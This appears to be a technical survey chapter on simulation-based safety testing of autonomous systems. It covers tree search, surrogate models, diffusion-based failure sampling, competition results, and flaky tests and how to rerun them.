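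However, the bonus $R_E$ must be large enough for a failure to earn more than a likelier near miss. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian at 5 metres in a run whose log-likelihoods sum to −10, for a total reward of −15. In another run the car hits the pedestrian, but the disturbances are less likely and their log-likelihoods sum to −40. The collision earns the higher total only if $R_E$ is more than 25. A tester who has no measure of distance can replace $-d$ with a large fixed penalty. The reward then no longer favours a near miss over an uneventful run, and the uneventful run probably earns more because it is more likely.

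The collision-avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the adversary controlled the run through random seeds. A seed is the starting value for a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step, the adversary supplies a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from $p$, then returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred and the miss distance. The list of seeds so far takes the place of the hidden state, because replaying it from the start brings the simulation back to the same point. This works only if every random process in the simulator depends on the seed.

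Almost any simulator can accept a seed, so the method is easy to connect. But neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated disturbances. If seed 41 produces a dangerous gust, seed 42 may produce no wind at all, so the adversary can't make small adjustments to a disturbance that nearly caused a failure.

Lee and colleagues choose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one more. At a node visited $N$ times, the search tries a new seed only if it has tried fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ there. With their settings of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node with 100 visits has about 25 branches. Without this limit, the search would try a new seed on every visit and never return to a promising one.

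If the node already has enough branches, the search follows the seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward from this point onwards in earlier runs that used the seed, $n$ is the number of those runs, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 100. After 100 visits to the node, a seed that the search has tried four times gets a bonus of about 107, and one it has tried 25 times gets about 43. The search therefore picks the less familiar seed unless its average reward is more than 64 lower.

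When the search reaches a list of seeds that is not in the tree, it adds the list and completes the run with random seeds. It then updates the averages along the path. It also stores the best complete run so far, because the ending of that run will often come from the random seeds. In tests on simulated aircraft encounters with equal computing time, the tree search found more failures as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none.

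The likelihood term does not guarantee plausible failures. In the truck experiment described earlier, the collisions from adaptive stress testing were much less plausible than those from the diffusion method. The reward also does not account for severity, and once the search has found a failure, the remaining steps only make that failure more likely.

Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two versions of a system. They ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when the new version failed and the old one didn't. Developers can use this to check whether an update has introduced a weakness.

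Other versions replace the tree with a neural network that takes the current state and outputs the next disturbance. Corso and colleagues say that this works for longer runs, because the network doesn't have to store every path, and that it can handle randomness the tester doesn't control. But it may need many more simulations, and its training can be unstable.

### Getting more than one kind of failure

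An optimiser that has found one failure often returns slight variations of it. It bases most new tests on the best ones so far, and after the first failure those all lie in the same part of the input space. Restarting from a different random input may not help, because the easiest failure to find the first time is usually the easiest the second time too. In one aircraft search by Lee and colleagues, all 28 failures came from 10 of the 2,700 starting situations.

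A simple remedy is to reward distance from the failures already found. If these are $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the search can minimise

$$\rho\big(f(x)\big) - \lambda \min_i D(x, x_i)$$

where $D$ measures how different two tests are and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts. If $\lambda$ is too small, the search returns to the old failure. If it is too large, the search collects unusual tests that pass. Corso and colleagues describe a stricter rule from one version of RRT, which adds a new state to the tree only if it differs enough from every state already there.

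The choice of $D$ matters too, because two very different obstacle arrangements can make a car crash in the same way, while moving one obstacle slightly can make it crash on the other side. In their full RRT, Elimelech and colleagues guide exploration with a distance that is a weighted sum of the difference between the scenes and the difference between the car's paths. This distance would also suit a diversity objective.

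A feature map keeps the best test of each kind. MAP-Elites is the best-known algorithm that uses one. For the hospital delivery robot in the first section, a tester might choose two features, the brightness of the corridor and the distance to the nearest person. Dividing each into ten ranges gives a grid of 100 cells. The search fills some cells with random tests, then repeatedly picks a stored test, mutates it and runs the result. It measures the new test's features to find the matching cell, and stores the test there if the cell is empty or holds a test with a higher robustness score than the new one.

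A crash with the mirrored trolley in a dark corridor can't replace a collision in a well-lit doorway, because the two belong to different cells. The finished grid also shows which combinations of light and distance lead to failures. However, 1,000 tests spread over 100 cells leave only ten for each, so the search may miss failures that take many small improvements to find. An empty cell may be impossible to reach, or the search may not have reached it yet. The features are also a person's guess about what matters. If the cause is the floor material, one fault could fill half the grid and look like 50 different failures.

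### How the tools compare

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools on shared models, including a car's automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, the line of five cars and a pacemaker. Khandait and colleagues report on eight tools in the 2026 edition. The rules called for ten trials on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Teams ran the tests on their own computers, and the organisers replayed the submitted inputs where possible to confirm the failures.

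Five of the tools choose inputs in different ways. ARIsTEO searches a surrogate and checks the results on the real model. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step based on how much the system's latest behaviour contributed to breaking the requirement. ForeSee uses tree search to choose part of a requirement and an evolutionary optimiser to look for inputs that break it. GLLMPro gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement, the signal names and the scores so far, and asks it for new inputs. Ψ-TaLiRo was entered with a form of Bayesian optimisation that tests several requirements together.

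This is how they and uniform random testing did on four requirements when every tool had to use the same form of input signal. Each cell gives the successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets:

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After changing into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (4.1) |
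| The last two of the five cars stay within 40 of each other | 10 (16.4) | 10 (8.5) | 10 (5.1) | 10 (38.8) | 10 (2.4) | 10 (18) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472.2) | 4 (981.8) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |
| The car stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,131.7) |

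Khandait and colleagues named no winner, and the numbers are only roughly comparable. CRLFal had a budget of 100 simulations, while Ψ-TaLiRo had 1,500 simulations to share among all the requirements of a model. Some teams also adjusted their tools to each problem. For example, the team behind another tool, ATheNA, studied each model and hand-wrote an extra score for each requirement.

Random testing found a failure in all ten trials for 15 of the 24 requirements on the hand-built models, and it needed fewer than 80 simulations on average for ten of those 15. In the first row of the table, most inputs fail, so a search has no room to improve on random testing. The third row is more surprising. Failures there are rare, and random testing took 472 simulations on average, yet ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded less often than random testing did.

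The speed limit in the last row suits search. The car exceeds 120 only if the driver holds the throttle almost fully open and barely brakes for 20 seconds, which covers four segments of each signal. If, for example, all eight values had to be within 5 per cent of their best setting, only about one random input in 26 billion would succeed. The robustness score should guide the search, since more throttle generally raises the top speed and so lowers the score. However, ATheNA's simulated annealing failed in all ten trials, even though its handwritten score rewarded high throttle and low braking.

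GLLMPro broke the speed limit with its first test in every trial. A person told that a car must stay below 120 and that one input is called "throttle" would probably try full throttle first. The benchmark has also been public for more than a decade, so GPT-5's training data may include it. Guessing from the requirement and the input names helps less when the requirement is harder to picture. For a requirement about how the distances between five cars change over time, GLLMPro found a violation in seven of ten trials, while random testing found one in all ten, using 37 simulations on average.

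The competition tests whether a tool can find one failure quickly, so it gives no credit for variety, and failures are common in many of its models. In a mature product, random testing may find no failures, as in the 2,000 random runs of the truck. Search can then help if the score falls steadily as the inputs get closer to a failure, but if the score stays flat until the system suddenly fails, search has no more information than random sampling.

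The form of the input can matter as much as the search. One requirement is that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. When teams could choose the form of the input signals, random testing found a violation in one trial out of ten, after 923 simulations. With the fixed form, in which the throttle and brake can jump only every five seconds, it found one in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average.

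## Learning where failures lie and generating inputs there

A search that simulates every input it considers wastes most of its time on inputs that pass. A *surrogate* is a fast model that learns from past tests to predict the result of a new one. It avoids much of this waste by letting the tester score thousands of candidates and simulate only the most promising.

How much this helps depends on how well the surrogate separates failing inputs from passing ones. Suppose a share $v$ of random candidates fail, and the surrogate flags failing candidates $L$ times as often as passing ones. If the tester runs only flagged candidates, the hit rate $h$ follows from

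$$\frac{h}{1-h} = L\,\frac{v}{1-v}$$

With $L = 10$, a surrogate raises a hit rate of 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. But if only one candidate in 100,000 fails, the same surrogate raises the hit rate to one in 10,000. Surrogates for very reliable systems therefore have to be much more discriminating, but these systems also produce the fewest failures to learn from.

### FATE-VLA

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) used surrogates to test four vision-language-action models for robots: EO-1, GR00T-N1.6, OpenVLA and π0. Each model had to grasp and lift an object in a simulator. Kanwal and colleagues chose this task because it is simple and the models had done best on it in earlier studies, so failures should be harder to find. Each test input is a scene defined by one of seven objects (such as an apple, a spoon or a Red Bull can), its position on the table and its orientation.

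One version of the method works like this:

1. Generate a set of random scenes and run the one that differs most from every scene tested so far. Repeat until there is at least one pass and one failure.
2. Train a random forest on the results.
3. Generate new candidate scenes, some of them close to earlier failures.
4. Score the candidates and run the one with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the data, retrain the forest and return to step 3.

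A random forest is a collection of decision trees, in this case 150. Each tree sorts scenes by a series of yes-or-no questions about the object, position and orientation, and the forest averages the trees' answers into a predicted failure probability $p_{\text{fail}}$. The score also includes $d$, the distance from a candidate to the nearest scene already tested, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\,d, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(0.85,\ \frac{i}{N}\right)$$

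Here $i$ is the number of the current test and $N$ is the total, 200. The search first favours unfamiliar scenes, then gradually relies more on the forest. Suppose one candidate has a predicted failure probability of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.9. At test 100 the second candidate scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. At test 170 the first scores higher, 0.71 to 0.39. The forest's weight is capped at 0.85, so distance always has some influence.

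Another version sorts random candidates by distance and runs the first one that the surrogate predicts will fail. If the surrogate predicts no failures, the search runs the most distant candidate.

Kanwal and colleagues repeated every 200-test search ten times. These are the median hit rates:

| Model | Random | Diversity alone | Sorting with forest | Weighted sum with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
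| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Choosing scenes for diversity alone was hardly better than choosing them at random, so nearly all the improvement came from the surrogate. Even a single decision tree reached 64.8 per cent on GR00T-N1.6, almost the same as the best forest. By the formula above, going from 35.6 to 65.3 per cent requires an $L$ of only about 3.4. OpenVLA failed on nearly every scene, so the surrogate had little to improve.

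Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T-N1.6 result as a drop in the success rate from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent, but the robot model was the same in both cases and only the scenes changed. The search moved its tests towards scenes where the robot was more likely to fail, which raises the share of tests that fail whether or not those scenes are common in use. A longer search might have produced a different figure, because the surrogate would have had more results to learn from. The 35.6 per cent failure rate without the search comes from random placements of seven objects in a simulator, so it doesn't measure how often the robot would fail in use either. The higher failure rate with the search does show that the failures follow a pattern that a simple model can learn from the object and its position.

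### Using an agent's training log

FATE-VLA starts with no data, but training an agent by reinforcement learning produces a log of thousands of episodes in different settings, including which ones failed. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on such data, used it to score randomly chosen settings, and tested the agent in those with the highest scores.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, turned this into a search tool called INDAGO. Its surrogate, a small neural network, predicts the chance that an agent will fail in a given setting, such as a car park layout. INDAGO measures how strongly each part of the setting affects the prediction, then changes the most influential parts to raise the predicted chance of failure. It runs the agent only in the settings where failure seems most likely. They tested it on three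 simulated agents, one that parks a car, one that controls a walking humanoid robot and one that drives a car along a track. INDAGO found 50 per cent more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were on average 78 per cent more diverse.

INDAGO's search maximises only the predicted chance of failure. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added difference from earlier tests as a second objective. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, keeps every setting that no other setting beats on both objectives (the Pareto front), rather than combining the objectives into a weighted sum. It can then pick the *knee point*, the setting with the best trade-off.

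Bartlett and colleagues counted different kinds of failure by grouping failed runs according to how the agent moved. Over 50 runs, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of seven kinds of parking failure, against five for INDAGO, and 5.5 kinds of driving failure, against three. Both tools found one kind for the humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus found fewer parking failures in total, 10 against INDAGO's 14.5, which is reasonable if the aim is to find different faults.

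Both tools predict a verdict directly from the setting, so they ignore the rest of the log, which records what happened at every step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, used those records to train a *world model*, which predicts how a situation changes from one step to the next. Given a new setting, their model predicts the agent's first action and its result, then the next action, and so on until the episode ends. At each step $t$ it also predicts $e_t$, the chance that the episode ends there if it has lasted that long, and $y_t$, a failure score for such an ending. The score for one predicted episode is

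$$s = \sum_t \Big[\prod_{u<t}(1-e_u)\Big]\, e_t\, y_t$$

The product is the probability that the episode lasts until step $t$, so each failure score is weighted by the probability that the episode ends at that step. DreamTest averages $s$ over several predicted episodes. Scoring 3,000 settings takes about 30 seconds, while a single simulator run can take tens of seconds.

Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted only new failures, those not already in the training log. The table compares the best search using DreamTest with the best search using another surrogate. Both use ensembles of ten models.

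| Agent | New failures with DreamTest | New failures with best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Random testing found an average of 0.5 new failures for the parking agent. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. The step-by-step prediction also mattered least for the humanoid. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a direct prediction from the same trained model and measured how well each version ranked failures above passes. On their scale, a random ranking gets a score equal to the failure rate and a perfect ranking gets 1. The score for driving fell from 0.393 to 0.177. The humanoid's score barely changed, from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the robot's starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

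Another weakness of training logs is that much of the data comes from an agent that was still learning. When Xu and colleagues reran most of the parking settings with the finished agent, 71 settings recorded as failures passed and 20 recorded as passes failed, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. A surrogate trained on the original log therefore partly learns where an earlier version of the agent failed.

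### Cheaper controllers and simulators

Testers can also keep the simulation and replace only its slowest part. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace neural-network controllers, which can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear ones. Their tool, Synthify, builds a *proxy program* that imitates the network with one or a few linear controllers, then uses simulated annealing to search for failures with the proxy in control. A failure of the proxy doesn't prove that the network fails, so the tester has to confirm it on the original system.

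Synthify also handles requirements with several parts, such as limits on both a car's heading and its distance from the centre line. Like the method of Zhang and colleagues, it works on one part at a time. It usually picks the most promising part so far, but sometimes picks at random so that it doesn't keep returning to the part that is easiest to break.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with Ψ-TaLiRo, one of the competition tools described earlier, on eight control systems. With the same number of attempts, Synthify's success rate was 83.5 per cent higher on average. It was also 12.8 times as fast at finding a single violation, and its violations covered 137.7 per cent more parts of the requirements. The comparison doesn't show how much of this speed advantage Synthify would keep on a controller that a few linear rules imitate badly.

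*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a detailed simulator with a simpler one that takes less compute. In tests on the driving software Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator modelled lidar readings and realistic vehicle physics, while the simpler one gave the software the true positions of obstacles and simplified the car's motion. Before the search, SimFusion runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict whether both will give the same verdict. During the search, it runs each new scenario in the simpler simulator if the predicted chance of a matching verdict is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.

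The simulators gave the same result in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. The less detailed simulators found only 11 per cent of the failures that the detailed ones found for Autoware Mini, and 25 per cent for FrenetiX.

Sorokin and colleagues gave four methods equal search time in three driving scenarios and checked the reported failures in the detailed simulator. The surrogate method predicted robustness scores and skipped the simulation when its prediction seemed certain enough. These are the average numbers of confirmed failures over six runs:

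| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing the road | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Highway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as detailed simulation alone, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs, and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. Most of the improvement over detailed simulation seems to come from using both simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier that chooses between them. When they replaced the classifier with a random choice, SimFusion's advantage over that version was only 17 per cent for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent for FrenetiX.

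SimFusion also missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator, this time using the more detailed one. Of these, 20 per cent of the pedestrian scenarios and 16 per cent of the highway scenarios failed. A pass in the less detailed simulator is therefore good enough to guide a search, but not to count as evidence that the car handles the scenario safely.

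### Generating failures with diffusion models

Surrogates usually choose among candidates that another part of the search proposes, but a generative model can learn to produce failing inputs directly. Recent work most often uses diffusion models, which many image generators also use. The training algorithm adds random noise to real examples in small steps until only noise is left, and trains a neural network to reverse each step. To create a new example, the network starts from fresh noise and removes it step by step.

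Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained such a model on sequences of disturbances. This is the diffusion method from the truck experiment in the first section. It aims to draw failures in proportion to how likely they are under the environment model $p$:

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\notin\psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

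If failures are rare, there are no examples of them to train on at first. Delecki and colleagues get around this by giving the network the robustness score of each training example, so that the tester can later request disturbances with a particular score. The training then works towards failure in stages:

1. Draw a batch of disturbances from $p$, simulate them and record their robustness scores.
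2. Set a threshold at a low quantile of the scores, such as the median, and train the model on the whole batch.
3. Pick target scores at random between the failure level and the threshold, and generate one disturbance for each target.
4. Simulate these disturbances, record their actual scores and add them to the data.
5. Retrain the model on all data that scored at or below the old threshold, and set a new threshold from the latest batch.
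6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Suppose the score is a car's closest distance to a pedestrian, and the median in the first batch is 8 metres. The target for the next batch is then 0 to 8 metres. If that batch has a median of 5 metres, the next target is 0 to 5 metres. With the threshold at the median, training ends only when at least half of the inputs in a batch cause failures.

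To draw failures from the finished model, the tester sets the requested score to the failure level, generates disturbances from fresh noise and simulates them. The system will still pass some of these simulations, because the generated disturbances don't always produce the requested score.

Delecki and colleagues compared the method with adaptive stress testing and with the cross-entropy method using two bell curves. Two of their five problems were hard for random testing. In one, the methods had to find sensor errors, described by 400 numbers, that made a simulated lunar lander miss its pad, which happens by chance about once in 1.8 million runs. In the other, they had to find 1,200 numbers that made an F-16 autopilot fail to prevent a crash into the ground, which happens by chance about once in 9,000 runs. Each method had 100,000 simulations for training.

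| Method | Lander: hit rate | Lander: coverage | F-16: hit rate | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

*Coverage* is the share of known failures that have a generated failure nearby. Adaptive stress testing had the highest hit rate on the lander but reproduced almost none of the variety of failures, because it kept finding one kind. Over five repetitions on the F-16 problem, the hit rates of the two older methods varied greatly, while the diffusion model's stayed close to 69 per cent. Training the diffusion model on this problem took about 7.6 hours, compared with 40 minutes for the cross-entropy method.

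To measure coverage, Delecki and colleagues had to collect 1,000 real failures by random simulation. For the lander, this took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. This would be impractical with a slow, detailed simulator, so testers of larger systems will rarely know which kinds of failure a generator has missed. Unlike the cross-entropy method, the training also doesn't weight examples by $p(x)/q(x)$, so a good match with the true proportions isn't guaranteed.

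*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports similar results for two cars at an intersection. The diffusion model covered 80 per cent of known failures, and the failures it generated matched the true distribution better than those from the cross-entropy method. But the diffusion method's hit rate was far lower on the commercial truck, so high hit rates on research problems may not carry over to a real product.

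### How surrogates go wrong

A surrogate can also make a search worse than random testing. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, work out when this happens for a method that multiplies the density of each generated test by $e^{\beta S}$. $S$ is the surrogate's score, which should be higher for tests that look more like failures, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search relies on it. The new chance of drawing a failure is

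$$P_\beta(\text{fail}) = P(\text{fail})\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta S}\mid \text{fail}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta S}\big]}$$

Suppose one test in 1,000 fails and $\beta$ is 5. If the surrogate scores failures 1 and passes 0, the chance of drawing a failure rises to about 13 per cent. If it scores failures 0 and passes 1, the chance drops to one in 148,000.

The first danger is having too few failures to learn from. FATE-VLA can't train its surrogate until it has at least one failure, which takes about three random tests to find for GR00T-N1.6. In the truck experiment, random runs caused no collisions, so a surrogate that learns only from verdicts could never have started training. Having only a few failures isn't much better. In the parking log, 132 of 5,099 episodes were failures, so a model that always predicts a pass would be right 97 per cent of the time.

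To prevent this, Xu and colleagues made failures more common in the training data. DreamTest's scores are therefore not reliable probabilities, and Xu and colleagues use them only to rank candidates. Another remedy is to predict the robustness score, so that near misses also provide information. The staged training of diffusion models works for the same reason. Imbalance between kinds of failure can also do harm. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a single model for a four-way intersection missed collisions with vehicles from some directions because the data was unbalanced. The remedy was to use a separate model for each scenario.

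Overconfidence is harder to notice. A decision tree makes a prediction for every input, including those far from any past test. If every test on the left side of a table passed, the tree may also predict a pass for an untested corner on that side, and only the distance term in the score would lead the search there. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a surrogate that raised the hit rate of drone tests from about 10 to 42 per cent, but its predictions transferred poorly between missions with different kinds of flight path.

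Overconfidence in a surrogate can make a search miss failures, as the cut-in scenario in the SimFusion experiment shows. The surrogate method found fewer failures there than detailed simulation alone, 87.7 against 128.7. It classified an average of 825 scenarios per search, but there was time to simulate only about 320 in detail, so most classifications relied on predictions alone. The method estimated its margin of error from the surrogate's average error on a validation set. Such a margin will be too narrow wherever the surrogate is less accurate than usual, and the search will then skip real failures. One alternative is to use Gaussian processes, which give higher uncertainty estimates far from past tests. They are discussed below in connection with estimating failure probabilities.

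Even when a surrogate predicts well, the search can concentrate on one region. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as detailed simulation alone, but they covered only 11 per cent of the known failure groups, compared with 60 per cent for detailed simulation. The sorting version of FATE-VLA had the highest hit rate on GR00T-N1.6, but it found failures with about 85 per cent of the objects, compared with 96 per cent for random testing. The weighted version's hit rate was 2.5 points lower, but it found failures with 97 per cent of the objects.

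DreamTest had the same problem on the driving agent when Xu and colleagues combined it with a genetic algorithm that started from failures in the training log. An average of 36.8 out of 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of recorded failures, and the other 3.8 were nearly all of one kind. Xu and colleagues suggest the surrogate was accurate enough to keep the search close to the failures it started from. When they used the same surrogate to rank a new pool of random tracks, they found an average of 12.2 new failures of nearly five kinds.

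## Inputs that fail in some runs and pass in others

In many systems, the same input can pass in one run and fail in another, but most of the searches and surrogates described so far label an input from a single run. An input with a failure probability $r(x)$ of 0.2 passes four runs out of five on average, so it will usually be labelled as a pass in a surrogate's training data if each input is run only once.

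### Where the randomness comes from

Some systems make random choices themselves. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies two of them. One is software from the lift manufacturer Orona that uses a genetic algorithm to decide which lift answers each call, so the same day's passenger calls can produce different assignments. The other is GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model that turns random noise into robot actions, so the same scene and instruction can lead to a firm grasp in one run and a missed grasp in the next.

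Simulators add their own randomness. A physics engine may run several calculations at once, and rounding errors depend on the order in which the calculations finish. A tiny difference can then grow until two cars collide in one run and miss each other in the next.

Message delays can also make results vary between runs. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but the other modules send it messages at slightly varying times, so it may work from a different snapshot of the road in each run. In one scenario, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. In the other four, it turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a car that had been waiting at the lights.

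*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) separates intentional from unintentional randomness. A simulator may deliberately vary how other drivers behave, and a fixed seed makes that repeatable. The seed doesn't control unintentional randomness, such as the order in which parallel calculations finish. The distinction also affects what $r(x)$ means. The lift software will make random choices in a real building too, so its failure probability is a property of the product. If the randomness comes from the simulator's rounding errors, the probability is a property of the system and simulator together.

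### How common flaky tests are

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, define two kinds of flakiness. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be the robustness scores from $n$ runs of the same input. Soft flakiness is their spread:

$$\text{SF} = \max_i f_i - \min_i f_i$$

An input is hard flaky if at least one run passes and at least one fails. If a car clears a cyclist by three metres in one run and five in the next, the input is soft flaky but not hard flaky.

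The experiments covered five combinations of driving software and simulator, and every test was run ten times. Four combinations had 1,000 random tests each, and the slowest had 100. For combinations with several requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars, the table gives the range across them.

| Driving software | Simulator | Hard-flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in autopilot | CARLA | 4–16% |
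| Pylot, built from separate modules | CARLA | 0–6% |
| Transfuser, a single neural network | CARLA | 0–40% |
| Built-in autopilot | BeamNG | 22–74% |
| Built-in autopilot on an empty one-lane road | BeamNG | 1% |

Amini and colleagues had already fixed the random seeds they could control. Judging by the last row, removing the other traffic is an easy way to reduce flakiness, but it also removes the collisions that testers most want to find.

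Soft flakiness was more common. Amini and colleagues called a test's spread negligible if it was at most 5 per cent of the largest spread for that combination and requirement. Between 4 and 98 per cent of tests exceeded this threshold. Such variation can mislead a search even if no verdict changes. If scores vary by half a metre between runs, a search cannot reliably rank two inputs whose scores differ by 20 centimetres.

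Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with a newer driving system, and 96 of them (43.6 per cent) were flaky. Only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. The driving software and scenarios differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. Their definition is also broader than hard flakiness, because a scenario counts as flaky if its number of violations changes between runs, for example from one collision to two.

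All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged when repeated, 217 of them within the first three sensor observations, which suggests that the divergence comes from how CARLA sets up a scene. The version of CARLA used in these runs also has a known problem in its collision detector, which may explain some of the verdicts that changed between runs.

Conventional software has the same problem. In *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated tests for 36 web interfaces that programs use to exchange data, and found flaky tests for 31 of them.

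These studies can easily miss rare failures. An input that fails in 5 per cent of runs has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so most such inputs pass all ten and appear stable.

### Rerunning the failures

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs that each fail 5 per cent of the time and ten that each fail 90 per cent of the time. Running each input once produces about 50 failures from the first group and 9 from the second. About 85 per cent of the failures therefore come from inputs that will probably pass when an engineer reruns them.

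The tester could keep only the inputs that fail three more times in a row. An input from the larger group does this with probability $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000, so almost certainly none of the 50 remain. For the smaller group the probability is $0.9^3$, or 0.729, which leaves about 6.6 of the 9. Requiring at least two failures in three reruns works better, because it keeps on average about 8.7 of the 9 and 0.4 of the 50.

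Sorting inputs like this is easier than measuring $r(x)$. If an input fails in $k$ of $n$ reruns, the natural estimate is $k/n$, but with few reruns it can be far off. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. Its lower limit $r_L$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or more failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper limit $r_U$ is the one at which $k$ or fewer would:

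$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}r_L^{\,i}(1-r_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}r_U^{\,i}(1-r_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

If there are no failures, the lower limit is 0, and if every run fails, the upper limit is 1. Some examples:

| Failures in reruns | 95% interval for $r(x)$ |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% |
| 4 of 20 | 6–44% |
| 20 of 100 | 13–29% |

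An input that passes most of the time can still fail three times in a row. The Apollo scenario failed in four of 20 runs, so its true failure rate could be from 6 to 44 per cent.

The run that first exposed the failure should not count towards $k$ or $n$, because the tester picked the input because of that failure. The method also assumes that the reruns are independent and have the same failure probability. Message delays can depend on how busy the computer is, so 20 runs on an overloaded machine might fail together. Zhang and colleagues ran their generated tests on two computers, and the failure rates differed noticeably for several of the interfaces.

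### Dividing the budget

Reruns use up simulations that could have gone to new inputs. Suppose a share $v$ of random inputs have failure probability $r$ and the rest never fail. If a tester has $B$ runs and gives each input $n$ of them, the expected number of failing inputs found is

$$\frac{B}{n}\,v\,\big[1-(1-r)^n\big]$$

For a fixed number of runs, testing finds the most failing inputs when each input is run once ($n = 1$). If 10% of inputs can fail ($v = 0.1$) and each of those fails in 20% of its runs ($r = 0.2$), 1,000 runs find 20 failing inputs on average when each input is run once, and about nine when each is run ten times. A tester who wants many different failures should run each new input once and rerun only those that fail.

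Amini and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In the Pylot setup, 19 of 1,000 tests led to a collision with another vehicle when run once, and 66 did so in at least one of ten runs. But running every test ten times took 10,000 simulations. At the single-run rate, using those simulations to run 10,000 different tests would have revealed about 190 that led to a collision.

In the example with 1,010 inputs, about 59 fail in their first run. Rerunning each of these three times takes 177 simulations and leaves about nine that fail reliably. Rerunning each of the nine another 20 times adds about 180 simulations. The whole procedure takes fewer than 1,400 simulations, three-quarters of them on new inputs. Making an estimate more precise by halving the width of its interval takes about four times as many reruns.

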